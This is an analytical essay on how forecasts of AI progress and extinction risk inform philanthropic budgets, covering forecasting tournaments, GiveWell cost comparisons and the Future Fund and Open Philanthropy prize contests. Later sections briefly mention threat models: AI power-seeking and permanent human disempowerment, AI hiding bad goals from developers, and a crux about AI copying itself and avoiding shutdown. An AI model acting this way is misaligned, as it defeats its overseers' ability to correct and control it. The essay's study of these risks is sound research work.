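Other forecasts from the same period also underestimated AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores by the widest margin. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022, a few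 months before ChatGPT appeared, thought AI was still years away from writing a high-school history essay.

LEAP's results so far support the same conclusion, but less firmly. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved and 14% means about two. GPT-5.2 therefore reached the 2030 forecast about five years early by solving about three more problems than the median expert expected for 2026, which is much weaker evidence than the five-year gap suggests.

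In spring 2026, LEAP asked experts and superforecasters to predict the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, tracks the record, which was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes by 8 May, before the survey closed.

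One group of forecasters did better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its survey's combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention. The participants had unusual views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%. Their success on benchmarks is some reason to take their view of the pace of AI seriously. But people who always expect fast progress will do well in any fast year, and the participants' estimates of the danger remain untested.

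In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts, including his own, against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts were also too low, and company leaders were slightly too high. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with the Forecasting Research Institute's staff, offers two explanations. Capabilities rise together, so the misses since 2022 may be one large error of the kind that good forecasters sometimes make. Alternatively, the superforecasters' usual method, which starts from a historical base rate and adjusts it slightly, may be unsuited to AI. If the second explanation is right, a funder should expect superforecasters to be too low again next year. So many misses in a row make that explanation more likely than the first, but the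 misses are too closely related to settle the question.

### From capabilities to extinction

An estimate of the risk of extinction from AI combines a judgement about whether very capable AI will arrive within the forecast period with a judgement about what will happen if it does. The record on benchmarks bears mainly on the first. In the XPT's follow-up questionnaire, participants assumed that such AI had arrived by 2070. Their answers suggest that if the superforecasters were wrong only about arrival, correcting that mistake would multiply their estimate of extinction by between four and five and still leave it well below the AI experts'.

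The correction is larger over shorter periods. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in LEAP's 2026 forecasts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The second figure is more than twelve times the first, compared with five times for the period to 2100. A government planning for the next few years therefore has more reason to worry about the underestimates than one planning for the century.

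These adjustments rely on the same people's answers about what advanced AI would do, which nobody can check. Someone who misjudged how quickly AI would improve may or may not have misjudged how it would behave, and benchmark scores give little indication of which. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The fine print defined a match by performance in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but they thought that passing such exams would not even show whether AI could replace workers, let alone whether it was dangerous.

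More recent forecasts suggest that expecting slow progress no longer explains superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. Among respondents who assumed that AGI would arrive this century, superforecasters expected it in 2047 and experts in 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that, since the previous summer, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on society more than experts had, though superforecasters' expectations remained slightly lower. Yet a few weeks later, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at less than half the experts' figure.

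The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the superforecasters will have been wrong about the pace of AI again, but the two groups could still disagree as much as before about whether AI will kill anyone.

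## Turning a probability into the value of a grant

The value of a grant to prevent AI extinction depends on how much of the risk it removes as well as on how large the risk is. For a funder who measures value in lives, the calculation is:

Expected lives saved per dollar = (people at stake × probability × share of the risk removed) ÷ cost

This example assumes that a $1 billion programme of safety research removes 1% of the risk of extinction, and it counts only the 8 billion people now alive. At the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, the programme saves 8 billion × 0.0038 × 0.01, or 304,000 expected lives, for about $3,300 each. At the AI experts' 3%, it saves 2.4 million, for about $420 each. At 10%, the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, it saves 8 million, for $125 each. The last estimate overstates the programme's value because the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment.

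The usual comparison is with GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists the average cost per life saved for money GiveWell directed to four programmes in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. The hypothetical programme costs less per life saved than all four at every probability, although at 0.38% its advantage over vitamin A is too small to be meaningful.

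Now suppose that the programme removes 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%:

| Probability of extinction | Cost per expected life if the programme removes 1% of the risk | Cost per expected life if it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $3,300 | $33,000 |
| 3% | $420 | $4,200 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 |

At a probability of 0.38%, the programme now costs six to nine times as much per life as GiveWell's charities. At 3% it costs about the same as they do, and at 10% it is still cheaper. Changing the share of the risk removed from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the cost by ten, while switching from the experts' probability to the superforecasters' multiplies it by eight. A funder who debates the probability at length but assumes a 1% share without discussion has therefore neglected an input that can affect the result about as much.

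### Guessing the share

The share of the risk that a grant removes is also harder to estimate than the risk itself. GiveWell's figures for malaria programmes draw on many high-quality studies that compare people who received medicine or bed nets with people who didn't. Nobody can run such a study on the survival of humanity, and even if the century passes without a catastrophe, nobody will be able to tell how much of the risk a given programme removed.

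A funder can at least break the guess into parts. Suppose technical failures of control account for half of the risk, and the programme has a 20% chance of producing a usable method of preventing them. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance AI companies would adopt the method, and that it would then prevent a fifth of such failures. Multiplying the four figures gives an expected 1% reduction in the total risk. If each figure were half as large, the reduction would be about 0.06%. These figures are invented, but a real funder's would not be much easier to check, and small changes to each would also compound.

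The share can also be negative. A grant could draw attention to AI in a way that provokes bad regulation, or could help a company build dangerous systems sooner. An estimate of 1% should therefore average over everything the programme might do, including harm.

It can be easier to ask what share of the risk the $1 billion programme would have to remove. To save lives at $4,500 each, roughly the middle of GiveWell's range, it would have to remove 0.73% of the risk if the probability of extinction is 0.38%, 0.09% if the probability is 3%, and 0.03% if it is 10%. Someone with experience of research funding may have a view on whether $1 billion could achieve that, even if they can't estimate precisely what it would achieve.

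The comparison with GiveWell is rough in two other ways, and both favour the AI programme. Malaria mostly kills children under five, who lose more years of life than the average person would lose in an extinction. More importantly, most people now alive will have died of something else by 2100, so a funder who counts only people now alive should give little weight to extinction in the 2080s. If the funder counts only the risk before 2050, the superforecasters' probability falls to 0.03% and the experts' to 1.1%. If the programme removes 1% of that risk, it costs about $42,000 per life saved on the superforecasters' figure and $1,100 on the experts'. The two groups' estimates now differ by a factor of 37 instead of eight, and the cost per life saved by GiveWell's charities falls between them.

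GiveWell (2026) warns readers not to take its cost-effectiveness estimates literally, because they are so uncertain. It uses them to compare grants and to decide whether a programme is good enough to consider. An estimate of the cost per life saved by AI safety work deserves at least as much caution. If that work appeared 10% more cost-effective than mosquito nets, that would be no reason to fund it, but a hundredfold advantage might remain even if a few of the guesses behind it were wrong.

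### Mean or median

The 0.38% and the 3% are medians, but an expected-value calculation needs a mean, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a funder thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The mean is 5.05%, and a programme that removes 1% of the risk in either case saves about 4 million lives in expectation. If the funder used the geometric mean instead (the square root of the two numbers' product), the probability would be 1% and the estimate would fall to 800,000 lives. The geometric mean gives too little weight to the possibility that the risk is 10%, which accounts for nearly all of the expected benefit.

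Alex Bates argued for considering the possibility that AI risk is lower in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, his entry in a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to give probabilities for six steps adapted from Carlsmith's argument, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe.

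Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. In each one, he picked a respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers. Just over half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The geometric mean was 1.6%.

Many of the results were low because high and low answers don't cancel out when they are multiplied. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth step at 100% doesn't raise that. Bates argues that people who reason informally about such chains tend to miss this, and concludes that the real risk is almost an order of magnitude lower than most experts think.

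That conclusion doesn't follow for a funder calculating expected value. Bates puts the simple mean of his simulations at perhaps 15%, close to the 18.7% he started with, so most of the fall to 1.6% comes from summarising the same results with a different kind of average. The hypothetical programme that removes 1% of the risk would cost about $83 per life if the risk is 15%, and about $780 if it is 1.6%. The $83 figure is the right one if the simulations describe the funder's actual uncertainty.

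Bates's estimates may be inaccurate because he drew each step independently, and he says his method is very sensitive to correlations between the steps. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to align may also think it will be hard to contain. If the answers are correlated, the geometric mean stays the same but the simple mean rises. When Bates asked his respondents directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, which one would expect if the answers were correlated, though people may also be bad at multiplying.

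One of the better reasons to be wary of the mean is that a few extreme answers can dominate it. In a group as small as the tournament's AI experts, a single person who said 90% would add about three percentage points to the mean, as much as the group's median. A funder who thinks this person is probably mistaken should give the answer less weight, and using the median is a crude way to do that.

The other is that the share of the risk removed may depend on how large the risk is. In the earlier example, the funder thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The technical problem is presumably easier in the safer case, so the programme might remove 2% of the risk there but only 0.2% in the more dangerous case. The expected reduction is then 0.011 percentage points. Multiplying the average probability by the average share gives 0.056 points, about five times too much. The funder has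 to estimate the benefit separately in each case and average the results.

Bates thinks cost-effectiveness matters more than the probability. In his view, it hardly matters for now whether the risk is 1%, 10% or 100%, because so much cheap, useful work is unfunded. This is true only if the work removes enough of the risk. If the $1 billion programme removes 1% of the risk, it beats GiveWell's charities at a probability of either 1% or 10%. If it removes 0.1%, it costs $12,500 per life at a probability of 1% and $1,250 at 10%, so it beats them only at 10%.

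### Future generations and the last dollar

These calculations leave out everyone not yet born. If extinction would also prevent 100 trillion future lives, the hypothetical programme would save 380 million expected lives for less than $3 each, even with a probability of 0.38% and a share of 0.1%. It would be more than a thousand times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The dispute between superforecasters and experts would no longer change that result, although it would still affect how AI compares with other threats to human survival. Whether a funder should accept the comparison is a moral question about how to divide money between worldviews.

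A future that large is possible only if humanity also survives every later danger. Suppose instead that each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, for ever:

1. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries in total, including this one.
2. A programme that removes 1% of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by 0.01 × *r*.
3. The expected gain is 0.01 × *r* × 1/*r*, which is 0.01 centuries.

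Someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 0.38% should value the programme equally, provided that each expects their own figure to hold in every later century. A higher risk means the programme removes more danger now, but it also means a shorter expected future to save, and the two effects cancel out. If 10 billion people live in each century, the programme saves the equivalent of 100 million lives, at $10 each. That is still far cheaper than saving lives with mosquito nets, but the programme's value is far lower than people calculate when they assume a vast and safe future.

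Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, made a similar point in a January 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. (80,000 Hours gives careers advice, and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.) She said that the funder was not convinced that the prospect of many more generations on Earth was enough to make existential risk its first priority. Unless the risk later falls to a much lower level, it cancels out the benefit of surviving this century. The people at Open Philanthropy who focused on the long-term future expected such a fall, perhaps after humanity had settled other star systems. Cotra said that, on their view, the future might be 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present.

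With numbers like these, almost any grant that reduces the risk at all looks better than GiveWell's charities, so GiveWell's cost per life saved no longer helps a funder choose between grants. A funder that plans to give away its whole fortune can instead require each grant to do at least as much good per dollar as the last dollar it will spend. That last dollar does the least good because the funder makes the best grants first. Cotra gave this as Open Philanthropy's reason for working on both AI and pandemics. Open Philanthropy thought AI was probably the bigger problem, but it expected its last dollar on AI to do less good than a dollar spent on biosecurity.

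The last dollar spent on a programme can save far fewer lives than the average dollar. Suppose that the final $100 million of the hypothetical $1 billion programme removes only 0.02% of the risk, rather than its proportional share of 0.1%. If the probability of catastrophe is 3%, the whole programme costs an average of $420 per life saved, but the final $100 million costs about $2,100 per life.

Cotra's estimate for the last dollar spent on catastrophic risk was roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in the risk. She and her colleagues wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could usefully absorb all of the funder's money without relying on tiny chances of enormous benefits. The estimate was for research to speed up the response to new pathogens, and they meant it to be conservative. At the time, Cotra thought that work on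 AI was more cost-effective.

Dividing $200 trillion by 8 billion people gives $25,000 per life, about five to seven times what GiveWell's charities spend to save one. A funder who counts only people now alive would therefore stop funding this work well before spending the last dollar, but one who expects a vast future would not.

If the hypothetical programme removes 1% of the risk, it costs $26 trillion per world saved at a probability of 0.38%, $3.3 trillion at 3% and $1 trillion at 10%. If it removes 0.1%, each figure is ten times higher. Only the most pessimistic combination, a 0.38% probability and a 0.1% reduction, costs more than $200 trillion, the conservative estimate for the funder's last dollar. But beating that estimate is a weak test, because the last dollar may do more good than that. If it could save the world at a rate of $20 trillion, the programme would fail at 0.38% even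 if it removed 1% of the risk. To turn down a grant for this reason, a funder needs a best estimate of what the last dollar will do, which is harder to make than a conservative one.

### The decision of 2016

Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority five years before that interview, without publishing a calculation of this kind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explained the decision using the funder's three criteria for choosing causes: importance, neglectedness and tractability. These include roughly the same factors as the calculation. Importance corresponds to the number of people at stake times the probability, and neglectedness and tractability are both reasons to expect a dollar to remove more of the risk.

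Karnofsky's main estimate was a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within 20 years. He held this "with moderate robustness", and held "with high robustness" that the chance was at least 1%. He gave no probability of catastrophe, but his impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, though perhaps likely enough to matter given the stakes. He had met people with very different opinions about the size of that risk and could imagine changing his own considerably within a year.

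The forecast affected two of the three criteria. On importance, Karnofsky thought the stakes were so much higher than in the funder's work on American policy that they outweighed the 10% chance of relevance within 20 years. On tractability, he had previously believed that technical work would be obsolete by the time transformative AI arrived. A reasonable chance that it would arrive within 20 years weakened that argument, because AI systems would then have less time to change. He said that if he had thought the chance within 20 years was negligible, AI would still have been a focus area, but a lower priority.

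The argument that the problem was neglected was more concrete. An earlier, brief Open Philanthropy review with the same title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had found two institutes working on it with budgets of about $1 million a year each, plus a $10 million donation from Elon Musk for research grants. In a field that small, a few million dollars more could plausibly pay for a lot of work that nobody else would fund.

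Karnofsky was more doubtful that the work would succeed. Tractability had long been his biggest reservation, and he listed several ways the funder might do harm, such as by encouraging exaggerated media coverage and premature regulation. He also worried that close advisers and the effective altruism community might be reinforcing his views. The funder had asked to speak with 35 AI researchers, including some it expected to be critical, and had spoken with 25 by the time he wrote. These conversations left him slightly more positive about the cause.

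He allocated mostly senior staff time. He saw few grants ready to make and did not expect to find very large ones that year, but he thought that time spent then would lead to better grants later. He planned to review the decision in about a year.

This makes the lack of a probability easier to defend. A year of staff time is a small, reversible commitment, and a rough case that the stakes are high and almost nobody is working on the problem may be enough to justify it. The three criteria are much less useful for deciding whether to spend $50 million or $500 million a year, because they don't show when the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

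Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the 10% figure, which came partly from conversations with technical advisers, was an important part of the case for giving AI so much attention from senior staff. By 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning a large expansion in its giving and wanted a firmer estimate. Cotra described the timing of transformative AI as "basically the most urgent question" among the empirical questions that could affect the budget, and she wrote a long report on it. A forecast of when the technology would arrive therefore influenced a major funder's priorities, but the probability that it would then kill people remained a matter of judgement.

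### A model with both sets of forecasts

Other work from the same funder did use the tournament's estimates. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asked whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science if terrorists could then engineer deadly viruses sooner. Matt Clancy was a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, and the report carries a disclaimer that its views may not be the funder's. It covers pandemics but not AI, partly because companies drive progress in AI while academics still make most of the fundamental advances in biology. The method would still work for any risk that comes with a benefit.

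Clancy compared the world as it is with one in which all science stops for a year. The pause costs people some income and health, but it also delays the dangerous period by a year. He then worked out how deadly that period would have to be for the two to balance. A simplified version in the report concerns a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins:

1. A year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25%. On Clancy's assumptions about how much people value money relative to health, this makes a life about 0.125% better.
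2. It also lengthens lives by about 0.26%. World life expectancy had been rising by about a third of a year every year, and he attributes 56% of that to science.
3. The benefits arrive slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. They come to about 0.39% of one life.
4. An extra year in the dangerous period exposes the child to an added chance of death, *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected cost is 2*d* lives.
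5. The costs and benefits are equal when *d* is about 0.2% a year.

Clancy's preferred version, which adds up the welfare of everyone now and in the future, has a break-even point of 0.12% a year.

He then converted the tournament participants' cumulative probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into annual risks. The superforecasters' answers implied an added chance of death of about 0.002% a year, and the experts' about 0.04%. The two differ by a factor of 20, but both are well below the break-even point, so a funder who counts only these deaths should speed up science whichever group is right.

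Adding extinction to the model changes the answer. The annual risk of extinction implied by the experts' forecasts is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, a funder who accepts the experts' figure should not accelerate science if the long-run future is worth more than 100 years of present-day welfare, which is a very low threshold for anyone who cares about future generations. With the superforecasters' figure, the funder should oppose faster science only if they place an extremely high value on the future. The choice of forecasters can therefore reverse the decision, depending on how much the future is worth, and Clancy says there is little evidence about its value.

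He leans towards the superforecasters. The tournament had only 14 biosecurity experts, so the case for slowing science depends on a small group's forecasts as well as on placing a high value on the future.

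## Stating in advance which estimates would change the budget

Clancy calculated a break-even point, which lets readers see which forecasts would reverse the decision before they choose whose forecasts to believe. A funder can do the same for its AI budget. If the funder will pay up to $4,500 per life saved, the hypothetical $1 billion programme meets that limit only if the probability of extinction is above about 2.8%, assuming the programme removes 0.1% of that risk. If it removes 1%, the threshold falls to about 0.28%.

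If a funder publishes its thresholds, other people can hold it to them. Suppose it spends $100 million a year on AI safety and announces that it would halve this if it came to believe the risk was below 1%, and double it if above 10%. If it later accepts an estimate of 0.5% and leaves the budget unchanged, anyone can ask why. A funder with no stated thresholds can quote high estimates in support of its grants and dismiss low ones as unreliable, and outsiders can't tell whether either affected its spending. One test of whether a forecast guides spending is to ask what other estimate would have changed the budget. If none would have, the forecast didn't influence the budget, though the budget may still be right for other reasons.

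Forecasters can also use thresholds to decide where precision is worth the effort. This funder doesn't need a study that distinguishes 3% from 6%, because either estimate would lead to the same budget. But a threshold holds only while the other inputs stay the same. As a field receives more funding, the next dollar removes less of the risk, so the probability needed to justify spending it rises.

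### The Future Fund's prize

The clearest public example comes from the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 it published three of its probabilities and offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of them to a stated threshold:

| Proposition | Fund's estimate | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe | 15% | 7% | 35% |
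| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund defined AGI much as the XPT did, as AI that can cheaply do any human job. It offered $1.5 million for moving either of the first two estimates below 3% or above 75%. The fund thought AI might be "a misguided sideshow" or might deserve even more of its focus, or that the fund might be working on the wrong aspects of the problem. It strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and said that finding out would change how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

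The thresholds are quite close to the estimates. Seven per cent is about half of 15%, and 35% is a little more than double it. If the fund meant the thresholds seriously, a change of roughly a factor of two would have been enough to alter its plans. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts differ by a factor of eight in their estimates of extinction risk.

Still, the announcement was a weaker commitment than it looks. The fund never said what it would do at each threshold, such as how much spending it would cut if it came to accept a probability of 7%. The probabilities were Nick Beckstead's, and he cautioned that his colleagues at the fund, which he led, and its donors might not share them. The fund also judged the prizes itself. Because entrants might doubt that people who had already spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake, it planned a separate panel of superforecasters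 who could award prizes to entries the fund had wrongly passed over.

The prizes covered only the size and timing of the risk, and several commenters said their best arguments were about whether money could reduce it. One pointed out that arguing the 15% estimate down to 1.5% would be very hard, while a tenfold change in the estimated cost of solving the problem would be much easier to argue for and would affect cost-effectiveness just as much. Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment and that the fund had started with something it could judge fairly cleanly. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but under these rules an entrant could have shown the fund's AI grants to be nearly worthless without winning one of the largest prizes.

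Others complained that they didn't know the fund's cruxes, the questions whose answers would change its views. Beckstead referred them to Carlsmith's six premises. He thought Carlsmith's probabilities were reasonable, though the final figure was perhaps a little low, and said an argument for a much higher or lower probability on one of the premises would probably shift his own view.

Some readers wanted the fund to reward small changes of mind in proportion to their size. Another commenter gave a good argument against this, which also explains why thresholds make sense at all:

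1. A funder thinks AGI is equally likely to come soon or late. It splits $100 million evenly between projects that help in each case.
2. Assume that each doubling of the money on either side does the same amount of extra good. The best split then matches the probabilities.
3. If the funder's probability of early arrival rises to 51%, it moves $1 million. Each dollar it moves does only slightly more good than before, and the whole change is worth about as much as adding $20,000 to the budget.
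4. If the probability rises to 60%, it moves $10 million, and the change is worth about $2 million.

A shift in the funder's estimate that is ten times as large is worth a hundred times as much. This assumes that the funder was already spending sensibly given its beliefs. If a prize is paid only when an essay moves the funder past a threshold, two essays that each move it halfway may both earn nothing, and a researcher with evidence on both sides has a reason to publish only one side.

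The contest was due to close on 23 December 2022, but FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note, in a personal capacity, that the fund was now very unlikely to pay any prizes, and nobody found out whether a winning argument would have changed how the fund allocated its money.

### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy revived the idea in March 2023 with a contest offering $225,000 in prizes, much less than the Future Fund had offered. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition. They hoped the prizes would encourage people who had begun an entry for the earlier contest to publish it.

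Entrants had to address one of two questions: the probability that AGI arrives by 2043, or the probability of existential catastrophe from loss of control if it arrives by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) reported in the rules that the judges' own probabilities ranged from about 10% to about 45% on the first question and from about 5% to about 50% on the second. The first range happens to match the Future Fund's two thresholds, and the second extends beyond both. Although the judges worked for the same funder, the Future Fund's rules would have put the most and least worried of them on opposite sides of a major reallocation.

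Open Philanthropy set no thresholds. It kept the judges anonymous so that nobody could write for one person's beliefs. The judges gave two-thirds of the marks for changing their beliefs about the probability of AGI or its dangers and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved. An essay could also count as informative if it changed the shape of a judge's probability distribution or identified a crux worth researching, even if the central estimate didn't change. These are sensible ways to reward research, but they don't connect the answer to a budget, so even a judge's move from 50% to 5% would have had no stated consequence.

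The contest drew 135 entries. The winners appear in Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*:

- **First prizes ($50,000 each):** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years. Quintin Pope argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its developers' control.
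- **Second prizes ($37,500 each):** David Wheaton put the chance that AI systems will by default hide bad goals from their developers below 1%. Freitas-Groff won for his survey of reference classes.
- **Third prizes ($25,000 each):** Michael Cohen argued that training AI to imitate people is probably safe. Bates won for his simulations of Carlsmith's argument.

Most of these essays give reasons for expecting less danger or a later arrival. This is some evidence that the judges were open to criticism of a cause their employer was funding, but it doesn't show that the criticism persuaded them. Schukraft cautions that the judges found some arguments in the winning essays much more convincing than others, and that they sometimes liked a clear case for a conclusion they rejected. He adds that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners, and other researchers shouldn't treat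 the list as a guide to what Open Philanthropy wants to fund.

In the same announcement, Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for the XPT, which had not entered the contest, and called its results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". They were a challenge because, assuming AGI by 2070, the tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, while even the least worried contest judge put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5%. Existential catastrophe includes outcomes other than extinction, which explains part of the gap, though probably not most of it for the judges whose estimates were near 50%.

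Schukraft reports no revised probability for any judge and no change to the AI budget. Open Philanthropy kept funding AI work, and within two months it was inviting applications for grants of up to $3 million. Any change in its total AI spending after 2023 would be hard to attribute to the tournament, because GPT-4 had come out that March and governments had begun to take an interest in AI.

If the award did not change the budget, Open Philanthropy may have doubted the superforecasters' estimates, or it may have concluded that AI deserved its budget even if they were right. The second is possible because, even at a risk of 0.38%, a programme that removes 1% of the risk is competitive with GiveWell's charities. If Open Philanthropy had published a threshold, outsiders could have told which explanation applied. The award is evidence that the funder took the challenge seriously, but it doesn't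 show whether the challenge affected spending.

### Looking for the source of the disagreement

A funder facing two sets of forecasts can also try to find out why they differ. Open Philanthropy paid for two attempts. In one, the forecasting company Good Judgment, which was to choose the Future Fund's panel, had superforecasters review Carlsmith's report and assign their own probabilities to his premises. The Future Fund started this project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another's answers on a shared platform, and gave their final forecasts in May 2023.

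| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Damaging power-seeking after deployment | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
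| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their medians multiply to a 42% chance that people have strong reasons to build systems that are hard to make safe, twice his 21%. But for the last three premises, which cover what happens next, their medians multiply to 0.5% and his estimates to about 25%. A funder who trusts the superforecasters should therefore focus less on whether the technical problem is real and more on how society would catch and contain the failures, because their low total depends on society doing so.

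The superforecasters' overall figure of 1% is about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their six medians. A median of people's totals needn't equal the product of the medians for each premise, so anyone who quotes a superforecaster estimate from this project should say which it is. The last premise involves more than forecasting, because whether it is an existential catastrophe for people to live on without power is substantially an ethical question. Carlsmith made this point when explaining his reluctance to defer on it. If a funder uses the superforecasters' medians for the first five premises and Carlsmith's 95% for the sixth, the product rises from 0.2% to 0.5%.

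The superforecasters also answered the Future Fund's question, or one very close to it. They gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. That is just below the fund's lower threshold of 7%. If the fund had survived and accepted that figure, it would have had to rethink its spending, by its own account.

Carlsmith, who worked for Open Philanthropy, changed his view only slightly, though the review and the XPT made him somewhat more sceptical of it. He reported that the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, that he was unsure how much to defer to superforecasters on long-term questions, and that he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. This is one employee's account, but it is more direct evidence of how the forecasts affected opinion inside Open Philanthropy than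 anything in the prize announcement.

After the XPT, critics suggested that the two sides had barely engaged with each other, and one participant recalled hardly any arguing in their group. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, tested that explanation in a small follow-up to the tournament. The follow-up was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) met eleven people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff or the wider effective altruism community.

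For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, argued online and held recorded video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI, so even this small fall owed little to the sceptics. Both groups could describe each other's arguments well by then, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation of the gap between their estimates.

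The two groups also agreed that powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived.

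The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would resolve by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants forecast the answer and said what they would then believe about catastrophe. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. The question expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer was expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points only to about 21.5.

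A crux can be useful to a funder even if it leaves the two sides far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how informative the better cruxes were with an equivalent question that has a 20% chance of a "yes". A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% would raise that estimate to 3.4% on a yes and lower it to 0.4% on a no. For a funder who shares the sceptic's view, a yes would push the estimate past the 2.8% threshold for the $1 billion programme in the opening example, so the question would have a one-in-five chance of changing the grant.

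Some sceptics thought their own estimates already justified action. One wrote that policymakers should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". For someone with this threshold, the dispute does not affect whether to act, although it may still affect how much to spend.

### The call for better benchmarks

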